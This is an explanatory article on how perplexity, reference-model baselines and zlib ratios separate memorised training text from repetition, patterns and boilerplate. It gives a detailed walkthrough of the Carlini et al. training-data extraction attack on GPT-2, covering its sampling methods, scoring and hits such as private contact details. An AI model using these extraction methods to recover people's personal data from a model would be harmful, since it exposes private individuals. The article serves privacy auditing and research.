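# Using perplexity to tell memorised passages from boilerplate, links and filler text

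## Perplexity, memorisation and the kinds of text that score low

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the tokens that appear in a passage into a single number, which is low when the passage was predictable to the model. Training lowers a model's perplexity on its training data, so researchers use perplexity to look for memorised passages, meaning training text that the model predicts much better than it would have without training on it. But a count from 1 to 100 also scores low, as does one sentence pasted twenty times, so a list of texts sorted by perplexity mixes these with the memorised passages.

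### The formula, with a worked sentence

If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its log-loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it, so the log-losses add up. Perplexity is the exponential of their average. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write it as follows for a passage of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a model *f* with parameters θ:

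$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here is "The cat sat on the mat" with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| mat | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The losses sum to 10.82. Dividing by the six tokens gives a mean loss of 1.803, and the exponential of 1.803 is a perplexity of 6.07. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about six equally likely tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured a higher perplexity, 12.38, for human-written web text under GPT-2 Large. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches only if it gives every token in the passage a probability of 1.

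### Why anyone ranks text this way

Training adjusts a model to minimise its log-loss on the training documents. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ideal solution would be to memorise what follows every stretch of text in the training set. Actual models stop well short of this. GPT-2's average loss on its training data was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, but an average can hide individual passages with far lower losses. Ranking passages by perplexity is one way to find them.

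Privacy is the oldest motive for testing whether a model has memorised text. A mail provider that trains an autocomplete tool on its users' messages needs to know whether the tool will suggest one person's phone number to another. Copyright holders, some of whom have sued AI companies, want to know whether a model reproduces their work. People who run benchmarks worry about contamination, because a model that trained on the test questions will score better than its ability warrants. And where a developer keeps its training data secret, an outside auditor has to rely mostly on the model's behaviour.

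Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method is to compute the text's perplexity and answer "yes" if it falls below a threshold. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text. An investigator who does not know what to look for can generate many samples and then use membership inference to pick out the probable copies, as Carlini and colleagues did in their attack on GPT-2.

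### Four sources of a low score

Repetitive text is the clearest example of low perplexity without memorisation. After enough copies of "I love you", a language model will give the next copy a probability close to 1, even if its training data contained no such page. Holtzman and colleagues found that a repeated phrase became more probable with each repetition for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. When they had GPT-2 Large generate text by always choosing the most probable token, its output had a perplexity of 1.50 and a repetition rate of 73.66%, compared with 0.28% for human text.

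Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of each token. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". One earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, both in sentences from books and Wikipedia and in strings of random tokens. Back-to-back repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text they trained the model on, so it can hardly have learned this by imitating human prose. The researchers suggest that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier.

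Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, sentences repeated up to 200 times. The probability of a typical token climbed steeply over the first few copies. By the end, it was about 99.75% in the least affected model, while in the most affected the chance of any other token was roughly one in 66 million. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, that a few repetitive documents in the training data may be enough to cause this behaviour. When they made one in a thousand training examples a loop in a synthetic task, the model's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat. On either account, the low perplexity comes from repetition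 within the text, so it doesn't show whether the particular phrase was in the training data.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, which makes the problem worse because predictable repeats lower the score of the whole text. If the cat sentence appears ten times in a row and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9 from the second copy on, the perplexity falls from 6.07 for one copy to 1.32 for all ten.

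Predictable patterns also score low, because a model can continue them from a rule or from general familiarity with similar text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which a model can do without having trained on that exact string. The paper's list of strings that one small model reproduces perfectly includes consecutive dates in July 2014 and numbered variable names. The "https://www." of a link and the field names of a web form are predictable in the same way. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) likewise sets aside completions that a model could produce from a simple pattern or template. Its sorting instructions give the old chain message in scrambled spelling that begins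 "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch" as an example of text that is not such a pattern.

A stock phrase is predictable in another way. Given the prompt "The murder was committed by", a model may well continue with "John Doe", simply because that is the usual placeholder name. The example comes from Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, who split a passage into a prefix *p*, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix *s*, whose prediction they score. Bayes' rule then gives two reasons why a suffix can be likely:

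$$P(s \mid p) = P(s)\cdot\frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The factor P(*s*) is large when the suffix is common everywhere, like "John Doe". The fraction is large when the suffix goes with this particular prefix, which Tiwari and colleagues treat as the sign of memorisation. This test works for stock phrases but less well for patterns. The numbers "51, 52, 53" are rare in general but almost certain after "48, 49, 50", so the fraction is large even though the model has memorised nothing.

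Lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler, can be predictable through either repetition or memorisation. The string in Ghosh and colleagues' list just repeats the words "lorem ipsum". But the usual continuation, "dolor sit amet", doesn't follow from any rule, so a model can predict it only because so many web pages contain it.

Boilerplate is standard wording that people copy from document to document, and models memorise it from all those copies. GPT-2 can produce the whole MIT software licence, which, according to Carlini and colleagues, occurs thousands of times in its training data. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) sorted low-perplexity output by its number of matches in the training data and found legal disclaimers, licence terms and HTML tags at the highest counts. A low score on such text correctly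 indicates that the model memorised it.

Boilerplate doesn't have to look like prose, either. Ghosh and colleagues' list includes a security hash, a long random-looking code that web developers paste into a page when they load a common script. Pythia-1B, a small open model, reproduces it perfectly, and so does OLMo-1B, which trained on a different collection of text. Both collections very probably contain the line, and both models memorised it, since nothing in the context determines the hash's characters. Ghosh and colleagues treat this kind of agreement as a sign that a string is predictable from context, which cannot be right for a hash.

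The remaining passages, which a model memorised from only a few copies, are the ones most investigators want to find. Examples include one person's contact details and a random identifier from a single web page.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied memorisation in Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large public text collection. It counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 84.27% of these passages had six or more copies in the Pile, 3.21% were repeating or counting templates, and 12.52% were neither. The last figure probably overstates the share of rare passages, because it includes whatever the paper's two template rules missed, such as program code in which a function numbered 5 precedes a function numbered 6.

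They also compared the perplexities of memorised and unmemorised passages in the largest Pythia model. The gap was widest for passages with about six copies and almost vanished for heavily copied text. So on boilerplate, where most of the memorisation is, perplexity hardly shows which passages the model can reproduce.

### One string, several sources

A single string can combine these sources, and links usually do. For example, a link might open with six tokens that a model predicts with probability 0.95 each, and end with six random characters drawn from 36 letters and digits, with one token per character. A model that never trained on this link can do no better than 1 in 36 on each random character, so the tail alone has a perplexity of 36. The whole link has a perplexity of 6.2, about the same as the cat sentence. If the model has memorised the link and also predicts each character in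 the tail with probability 0.95, the whole link's perplexity is 1.05. The opening contributes the same amount in both cases, so only the tail provides evidence of memorisation.

If the same six characters follow 94 tokens of stock wording, the perplexity of the whole passage is 1.30, even though the model predicts the characters no better than chance. A long passage can therefore have a score that suggests memorisation when the model has not memorised the one part that could prove it. For real links, Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting GPT-2 with the opening and checking whether it produced the rest.

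### Rare text and the two questions

Carlini and colleagues define *k*-eidetic memorisation, named after eidetic (photographic) memory, to separate memorised text that is common, such as a licence, from memorised text that is rare, such as a stranger's phone number. A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training documents. It is extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation. Memorisation is more striking when *k* is smaller. Because *k* counts documents rather than occurrences, a code that appears 300 times but only on one web page still has *k* = 1. They use only short prefixes, because a prompt such as "Repeat the following sentence", followed by the string, would make any string extractable.

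The definition accounts for boilerplate but not for predictable patterns. One example from Prashanth and colleagues is a list of links to successive seasons of a Turkish football league. The list occurs once in the Pile, and a Pythia model completes it exactly. This formally counts as memorisation with *k* = 1, although anyone could work out the third link from the first two.

Which low scores count as mistakes depends on what the investigator is asking. "Was this in the data?" and "Is this rare text the model should not know?" have different answers for the same string:

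| Source of the low score | "Was this in the data?" | "Is this rare text the model should not know?" |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate repetition | No evidence either way | No |
| Predictable pattern | No evidence either way | No |
| Boilerplate, many copies | Yes | No |
| Passage with few copies | Yes | Often |

Whether boilerplate counts as a useful finding depends on what the investigator is looking for. Someone auditing a secret training set should keep the MIT licence as a correct but modest finding, since it shows that the licence was in the data but not that any particular program carrying it was. Someone looking for privacy leaks should discard it. No perplexity threshold can serve both purposes, because a memorised licence and a memorised phone number can both score close to 1. Separating them requires counting copies or comparing their scores with a baseline, and a baseline that also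 predicts licences well will filter them out even if the investigator wants to keep them.

Copyright does not fit either question neatly. A famous song lyric may be on thousands of web pages and still be protected, so a filter that keeps only rare text would discard infringing lyrics along with cookie notices. Privacy has similar exceptions. Carlini and colleagues mention a company whose staff constantly discuss an unreleased product by name. The name would have a large *k* in a model trained on their messages but would still be secret.

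## Why comparison with a baseline helps, and what the baseline decides

A passage can have a low perplexity because the model trained on it, or because any competent model would predict it well. A baseline helps separate these cases. If a second model that never trained on the passage also predicts it well, the passage is simply easy. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the second model's score from the first's, and calls this difficulty calibration. The paper tests it on classifiers of images and tabular records, where easy examples that the model never trained on can get similar raw scores to hard ones that it did. Calibration improved the loss-based test in eight of nine settings. On German credit records, for example, the AUC rose from 0.542 to 0.648. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member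 scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### The calibrated score

For language models, the calculation needs a target model, which is the one under investigation, and a reference model that splits text into the same tokens. At each token, subtract the reference's log-probability from the target's, then average over the passage:

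$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln p_{\text{target}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

*S* therefore equals the reference's average log-loss minus the target's. It is positive when the target predicted the passage better. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

A token adds nothing to the sum when both models give it the same probability, whether that is 0.95 or one in a thousand. Suppose the target has memorised the link with six predictable opening tokens and six random characters, and gives all twelve tokens a probability of 0.95. The reference gives 0.95 to each opening token but only 1 in 36 to each random character. The opening tokens then contribute nothing, and each random character contributes ln(0.95 × 36), or 3.53 nats. The average over the whole link is 1.77 nats per token, all of it from the random characters, which a model could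 predict this well only by memorising them.

Splitting each log-loss into parts shows what the subtraction removes and what it leaves. Let *d* be the log-loss that the target would have had on the passage without training on it, and let *m*_target be the amount by which training on the passage lowered that loss. The target's log-loss is then *d* − *m*_target. The reference's is *d* + *g* − *m*_ref, where *m*_ref is the reduction from any training of its own on the passage, and *g* is how much worse the reference is at this sort of text for all other reasons. Subtracting the target's log-loss from the reference's gives

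$$S = m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{ref}} + g$$

*S* no longer depends on the difficulty *d*, which made repeated phrases and memorised phone numbers look alike. But *S* measures the target's memorisation only if the reference memorised none of the passage and is otherwise just as good at predicting such text. The ideal reference would be the same model trained without the passage, which usually requires another training run.

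Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, derive the same quantity from data compression. A compressor can use a language model's probabilities to encode a text, and the compressed length is then close to minus the text's log-probability. They define a model's unintended memorisation of a text as the number of bits saved by adding the model to an encoder that already has the reference model. In practice, the encoder uses whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability, so their measure is the total of the log-probability differences, converted to bits, or zero if that total is negative. A 40-token passage with an *S* of 3.2 would count as about 185 bits of memorisation.

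Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much subtracting a baseline helps. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after preparing pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty and inserting one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. With difficulty matched, the target model's log-loss alone was barely better than chance at identifying documents inserted once, with an AUC of 0.519. Using the published checkpoint from just before this stage as the baseline raised the AUC to 0.603. A baseline trained on the original data in a different order gave 0.745, and one trained in the same order, differing only in the substituted documents, gave 0.767. Even with that last baseline, the scores of inserted and omitted documents overlapped heavily, because one exposure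 lowered a document's log-loss by only 0.022 nats per token on average.

### What each reference leaves over

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuned models that memorise personal records, rewrites most published memorisation scores as comparisons with a reference. It states, "The reference decides which predictive advantage counts as memorization." The simplest reference is a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000, every token then has a log-loss of 10.8 nats under the reference, so *S* is 10.8 minus the target's log-loss and ranks passages exactly as perplexity does. Ranking by perplexity therefore treats everything the target has learned, including grammar and counting, as memorisation.

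Using a general language model as the baseline largely cancels the effect of grammar, stock phrases and counting on the target's perplexity. It does the same for loops of repeated text, since many kinds of model predict them. The remaining difference reflects whatever the target learned that the general model did not. This includes memorised passages, but also the vocabulary and conventions of any subject the target learned more thoroughly.

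A smaller model trained on the same data is a more targeted baseline, and Carlini and colleagues used one with GPT-2. Both models saw thousands of copies of the MIT licence, so its effect should largely cancel out. The smaller model has less capacity to memorise, so the researchers conjectured that it would miss some of the rare strings that the larger one had memorised. The method depends on that conjecture because the baseline was trained on every passage the investigator hopes to find. The comparison also picks out text that the larger model predicts better through skill rather than memorisation.

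They also suggested comparing the target with a model trained on separate data, which is unlikely to have memorised the same rare strings. This model can be as large as the target, so it need not be less capable. Separate data is hard to find, however, because large web collections share a lot of text. For example, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B both memorised the same security hash, so it would have low perplexity under both models and comparing them would not reveal it.

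For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is the same model before fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues for this choice because the difference between the two models' scores directly measures what fine-tuning changed, and because the test needs no extra training, only one pass of the text through each model. Boilerplate memorised in the original training mostly cancels out, but so do other passages memorised then, so the comparison cannot reveal them. The remaining difference reflects everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including the subject and style of the new data as well as particular passages.

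Some baselines need no second language model. Zlib, a general-purpose file compressor, shortens text by replacing strings that occurred earlier in it, so the compressed size is a rough measure of how repetitive the text is. Other methods run the target model on altered copies of the text, for example with a few words replaced or all letters in lower case, and measure how much its log-loss rises. This comparison does not filter out a memorised licence, because changing the wording makes the licence harder to predict. It does not filter out predictable patterns either. Changing one number in a count from 1 to 100 raises the log-loss sharply, even if the model predicted the original count from a rule.

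### Four passages and five rankings

How the two scores are combined matters, as does the choice of reference. The following example uses invented numbers for four passages with the same number of tokens. The reference is a smaller model from the target's family.

| Passage | Target log-loss | Reference log-loss | Zlib bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 140 |
| Repeated phrase | 0.1 | 0.12 | 25 |
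| Rare contact details | 0.3 | 3.5 | 150 |
| Ordinary prose | 3.0 | 3.2 | 150 |

The next table gives five scores for each passage, with ranks in parentheses. Rank 1 is the strongest sign of memorisation. The two differences are reference minus target, so high values rank first. The ratio is target divided by reference, so low values rank first, as they do for perplexity and for log-loss divided by zlib size.

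| Passage | Perplexity | Log-loss difference | Log-loss ratio | Perplexity difference | Log-loss / zlib bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1.11 (joint 1) | 0.10 (3) | 0.50 (2) | 0.12 (3) | 0.0007 (1) |
| Repeated phrase | 1.11 (joint 1) | 0.02 (4) | 0.83 (3) | 0.02 (4) | 0.0040 (3) |
| Rare contact details | 1.35 (3) | 3.20 (1) | 0.09 (1) | 31.8 (1) | 0.0020 (2) |
| Ordinary prose | 20.1 (4) | 0.20 (2) | 0.94 (4) | 4.45 (2) | 0.0200 (4) |

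Perplexity ranks the contact details third, behind two passages that a privacy investigator would discard. All three scores that use the reference model rank the contact details first. The zlib score moves the repeated phrase down to third, because the phrase compresses to 25 bytes, which is very small for its length. But the licence stays first, because zlib has no store of common documents and compresses a licence about as well as any other prose of the same length.

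Dividing log-loss by zlib size can also mislead when passages differ in length. Log-loss is an average per token, while compressed size grows with the passage, so longer passages get lower scores just because they are longer. This did not affect Carlini and colleagues, whose samples were all 256 tokens long. For passages of different lengths, it is safer to divide total log-loss by compressed size.

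The order of the remaining passages depends on whether we use the difference or the ratio. Ordinary prose comes second by difference, because its gap of 0.2 nats is twice the licence's. It comes last by ratio, because the target's loss is only 6% lower than the reference's on prose but 50% lower on the licence. The ratio seems more sensible here, because a larger model usually predicts ordinary prose a little better than a smaller one, and that general advantage could easily account for 0.2 nats out of 3.2.

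The ratio becomes unreliable, however, when both losses are close to zero. If the target had memorised the licence slightly better, with a log-loss of 0.01, the ratio would fall to 0.05 and the licence would rank above the contact details. The difference would rise only from 0.10 to 0.19. The difference also has a direct meaning, which the ratio lacks. A difference of 3.2 nats means that the target made each token of the contact details about 25 times as probable as the reference did, on a geometric average.

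Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both the ratio and the difference on the same data in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. On three of their datasets, the ratio had AUCs of 0.703, 0.781 and 0.769, against 0.692, 0.742 and 0.719 for the difference. With only 1% of non-members flagged, the ratio found more members on one of these datasets, fewer on another and the same share on the third. The ratio's advantage is small, and it may not hold at the top of a ranking, which is the part an investigator reads.

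Subtracting raw perplexities gives the same order as subtracting log-losses for the passages in the table, but it is a worse method because the exponential magnifies gaps in text that is hard to predict. A garbled passage with log-losses of 6.0 and 6.2 has the same 0.2-nat gap as the ordinary prose, but its perplexities are 403 and 493. That difference of about 89 would rank it far above the contact details.

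### When the reference trained on the same text

If the reference also trained on the contact details and had a log-loss of 0.4 on them, *S* would fall from 3.2 to 0.1, the same as for the licence. This error hides memorised text but does not produce false alarms. It is hard to rule out, because an investigator often does not know exactly what the reference trained on. Morris and colleagues accept some of this risk in their experiments on text. Their reference is a larger model of the same family, trained on a much larger collection that includes all of the target's training data. It has at least as much general skill as the target, but *S* will be too low for any passage it has memorised.

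### When the reference is weaker

A weaker reference causes the opposite error, making ordinary skill look like memorisation. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a request for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can do the arithmetic can give the answer without having memorised it. But if the reference cannot do the arithmetic, *S* will be large on every digit it fails to predict.

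Fine-tuning makes this a common problem, because the original model is weaker on the new subject. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 texts from a collection of synthetic lessons and compared it with the original model. Average log-loss fell by 0.393 nats per token on the training texts and by 0.331 on held-out texts from the same collection, so about five-sixths of the drop did not depend on training on the particular text. The largest drops were on terms common to the whole collection and were about as frequent in held-out texts as in training texts.

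The problem can arise even with a nearly identical reference. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and the target became better at predicting papers in general. Its advantage over the reference was 0.042 nats per token on papers kept out of the training data, and inserting a paper added only 0.023. Anyone who took a positive *S* as proof of training would have wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the held-out papers.

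Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar effect when they used *S* during training, penalising any token that the target predicted better than the reference did. On student essays, the original model was the worst of the references they tried. It led them to penalise everything the target learned from the essays, so the target lost much of its gains from fine-tuning and still memorised nearly as much personal information as it did without the penalty. A reference trained on the other half of the essays worked better.

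The original model may still work as a reference for ranking. If all the candidates come from one source, the shared improvement raises their scores by a similar amount, so it has less effect on their order. This improvement matters most when someone compares texts on different subjects or judges a single passage by whether *S* exceeds zero. The usual remedy is to set the threshold using similar texts that the target certainly did not train on.

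### When the tokenisers differ

The formula for *S* assumes that both models divide the passage into the same tokens, but models from different families usually don't. Suppose a string has a total log-loss of 40 nats under both models, but the target's tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens and the reference's into 40. The target then averages 2.0 nats per token and the reference 1.0, so the target appears to be much worse at predicting the string, although both models gave it the same probability.

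Dividing by something that belongs to the text solves this. The usual measure is bits per byte, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends for comparing models with different tokenisers. For a text of *N* tokens and *B* bytes with an average log-loss of ℓ,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

In the example, both models score 0.96 bits per byte. The calibrated score then becomes the reference's bits per byte minus the target's.

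This correction is not perfect. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated bits per byte for untrained models that give every token the same probability. Since none of these models has learned anything, a neutral measure would score them all equally. Instead, the best-scoring vocabulary size was about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. Two released tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. That figure shows how large the bias can be, but it does not give the bias between any two trained models, whose predictions are far from uniform.

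The results for different languages suggest that the bias varies with the kind of text. A constant bias would shift every passage equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but a varying one could put a list that mixes English prose, code and links in the wrong order. A reference model with the target's own tokeniser avoids this bias and allows a token-by-token comparison.

Feeding the target's token numbers straight into the other model is no substitute for converting to bytes, because the same number stands for a different piece of text in each vocabulary. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) measured the damage for a method that compares two models token by token, using models fine-tuned on clinical notes:

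| Target | Original model as reference | Related model, same vocabulary | Different vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.525 |
| GPT-2 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

Switching to a related reference model lowered the AUC only slightly, but using one with a different vocabulary brought it close to chance on Qwen.

### When averaging hides a short passage

Averaging over a long text can hide memorisation even when the target is compared with a reference. Suppose the six random characters from the link follow 94 tokens of stock wording that both models predict equally well. If only the target has memorised the characters, each one adds 3.53 nats to the difference between the models, but the average difference over all 100 tokens is 0.21 nats. That is about the same as for the ordinary prose in the invented example, where nothing was memorised.

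An investigator who knows which part matters can average over that part alone, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do with names and phone numbers. Otherwise, the investigator can search for it with a sliding window. Carlini and colleagues took the lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, but perplexity alone also picks out runs of stock wording. Calculating *S* in each window cancels the effect of stock wording. A 50-token window that contains the six characters scores 0.42, and a six-token window placed exactly over them scores 3.53. However, a long text contains many short windows, and one may score highly by chance.

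Chen and colleagues slide windows of several sizes along the text and count one vote per window, according to which model has the lower loss there, so the score does not rely on a single extreme window. A vote records only which model did better, so one specialist term with an enormous drop in loss cannot dominate the score as it can dominate an average. The method's average AUC over eleven datasets was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier method.

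Their gain probably doesn't come from finding memorised phrases. They found that the tokens with the largest differences between the two models were scattered almost at random through the text, in members and non-members alike. Membership showed most clearly on tokens where fine-tuning had made the predictions worse, because the damage was slightly smaller in texts that the model had trained on. Voting across windows combines many such small differences over a whole document, which is a different task from finding one memorised code in a page of boilerplate.

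## Ranking a model's own output: GPT-2 and code models

Ranking a model's own output against a baseline began with Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit, after stripping out the HTML and removing duplicate documents. It released the model but not the training text, so the researchers could not accidentally tune their method to that text, but they could ask OpenAI to check their results against it afterwards. They attacked GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters.

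### The first attempt

They began with the simplest version. They gave the model only a start-of-document marker and had it write 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, sampling each token from the 40 most probable. They then sorted the samples by perplexity and read those with the lowest.

Ranking GPT-2's samples by perplexity turned up the full MIT licence, the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live, and the Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. GPT-2 had memorised all of this text, but probably from many copies of each item. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Other low-perplexity samples were not memorised, and most of these just repeated one phrase.

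In this attempt, the sampling kept producing the same few documents, and the score did not distinguish memorised passages from repetitive loops. The researchers changed both the sampling method and the score.

### Three ways of sampling

They kept the original method, which they call top-*n* sampling, for comparison. Its weakness is that a sample has to be probable from its first word, so many samples start the same way.

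The second method varies the opening by changing the temperature. A language model computes a number *z*ᵢ for each token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

The temperature *t* is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. If one token's logit is 5 higher than another's, it is 148 times as probable at *t* = 1 but only 1.65 times as probable at *t* = 10. At a constant high temperature, a random choice would soon lead the model away from any memorised passage it had started, so the researchers began at 10 and lowered the temperature to 1 over the first 20 tokens.

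The third method started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from a real web page. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, rather than from Reddit links, to reduce overlap with GPT-2's training data. Each method produced 200,000 samples, for a total of 600,000.

### Six scores

The researchers ranked each set of samples in six ways. In the table, ℓ is a model's average log-loss on a sample, and samples with low scores rank near the top.

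| Score | Formula | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(ℓ) under GPT-2 XL | Memorised text is predictable |
| Small | ℓ under XL ÷ ℓ under GPT-2 Small | A model with about 120 million parameters should memorise fewer rare strings |
| Medium | ℓ under XL ÷ ℓ under GPT-2 Medium | The same, with about 340 million parameters |
| zlib | ℓ under XL ÷ size after zlib compression | Repetitive text compresses well |
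| Lowercase | perplexity of the sample ÷ perplexity of the sample in lower case, both under XL | Memorised text often depends on exact capitals |
| Window | lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens under XL | A memorised string may sit inside unfamiliar text |

The lowercase score is low for a memorised error log full of capitals, because the log is much harder to predict in lower case. Lowercasing a loop barely changes how predictable it is, so its ratio is close to 1. The score can't detect memorisation in a passage without capitals, because the ratio is always exactly 1.

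The window score has no baseline, so loops and licences still do well on it.

### Choosing and checking the candidates

Combining three sampling methods with six scores gave 18 ranked lists. The researchers took 100 samples from the first 1,000 places of each list, favouring those near the top. A fraction √(*k*/1000) of the 100 came from the first *k* places, so half came from the first 250.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" removed near-duplicates during selection, treating a sample as a duplicate if at least half of its three-word sequences also occurred in another sample. Otherwise, copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines could have filled much of a list, with each copy counted as a success.

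Four authors then divided up the 1,800 candidates and searched the web for each one. A candidate counted as memorised if a non-trivial part of it exactly matched text on a page that Google found. GPT-2's creators also compared all 1,800 with the training data, looking for the same three-token sequences close together. This could confirm a match but not reveal memorised text that the authors had overlooked.

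### Results for GPT-2

The table gives the number of memorised samples among each 100 candidates. The last column adds up each row.

| Score | Top-*n* | Temperature | Web-page openings | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 |
| Small | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 |
| Window | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 |
| Lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 |
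| Unique examples | 191 | 140 | 273 | 604 |

The rows add up to 734, but some texts appear under more than one score, which leaves 604 unique examples. Carlini and colleagues divide 604 by 1,800 to get an overall success rate of 33.5%. Counting the repeats as well gives 41%.

Every other score beat perplexity under all three sampling methods, and zlib always did best. But each figure comes from only 100 candidates, so a gap of about ten points could be chance, and the results don't firmly establish that zlib, at 67, is better than lowercase, at 60.

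Even without a baseline, the window score raised the number of hits on top-*n* samples from 9 to 33. Changing the sampling helped about as much as changing the score. Starting the samples with web text raised the number of hits for perplexity alone from 9 to 39, while switching from perplexity to the Small score on the original samples raised it to 41. Starting with web text may have kept GPT-2 from getting stuck in loops, though the study did not test this.

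### What counted as a hit

A hit meant that the text was in the training data. It did not have to be rare. The researchers sorted the 604 examples by hand, and some fell into more than one group:

| Kind of text | Examples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items, such as countries or games | 54 |
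| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Working links | 50 |
| Named individuals outside the news | 46 |
| High-entropy strings, such as random identifiers | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Source code | 31 |
| Lists of numbers | 10 |

The 54 licences and notices are no use to a privacy investigator. Many of the 50 links contain random characters, which is good evidence of memorisation, but a link to a popular page counted as much as one that occurred in a single document. The lists of numbers are the weakest hits. They include counting, the Fibonacci numbers and the digits of π. A web search would find a match for a count even if GPT-2 had memorised nothing.

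Many of the news examples are also close to boilerplate. A large number came from one site, The Hill, and most of these followed the same template. It had two words run together, followed by headlines separated by vertical bars, with "MORE" and "ADVERTISEMENT" in capitals. The duplicate check compared wording, so it let through many pages with the same layout but different headlines.

At the other extreme, the study found an identifier that occurred in only one training document, the usernames of six people from a single chat log, and contact details for private individuals in 16 samples. The scores differed greatly in how much of this rare material they found:

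| Score | Hits | Licences and notices | High-entropy strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51 | 11 | fewer than 5 |
| zlib | 172 | 31 | 1 |
| Window | 119 | 16 | 8 |
| Small | 141 | 12 | 13 |

The Medium score found 10 high-entropy strings. Zlib had the best overall hit rate but was nearly useless for finding such strings, with only one in 300 candidates, probably because dividing by compressed size leaves widely copied text near the top. The lowercase score's 135 hits included 39 news items and 29 log files, the kinds of text its formula ranks highly.

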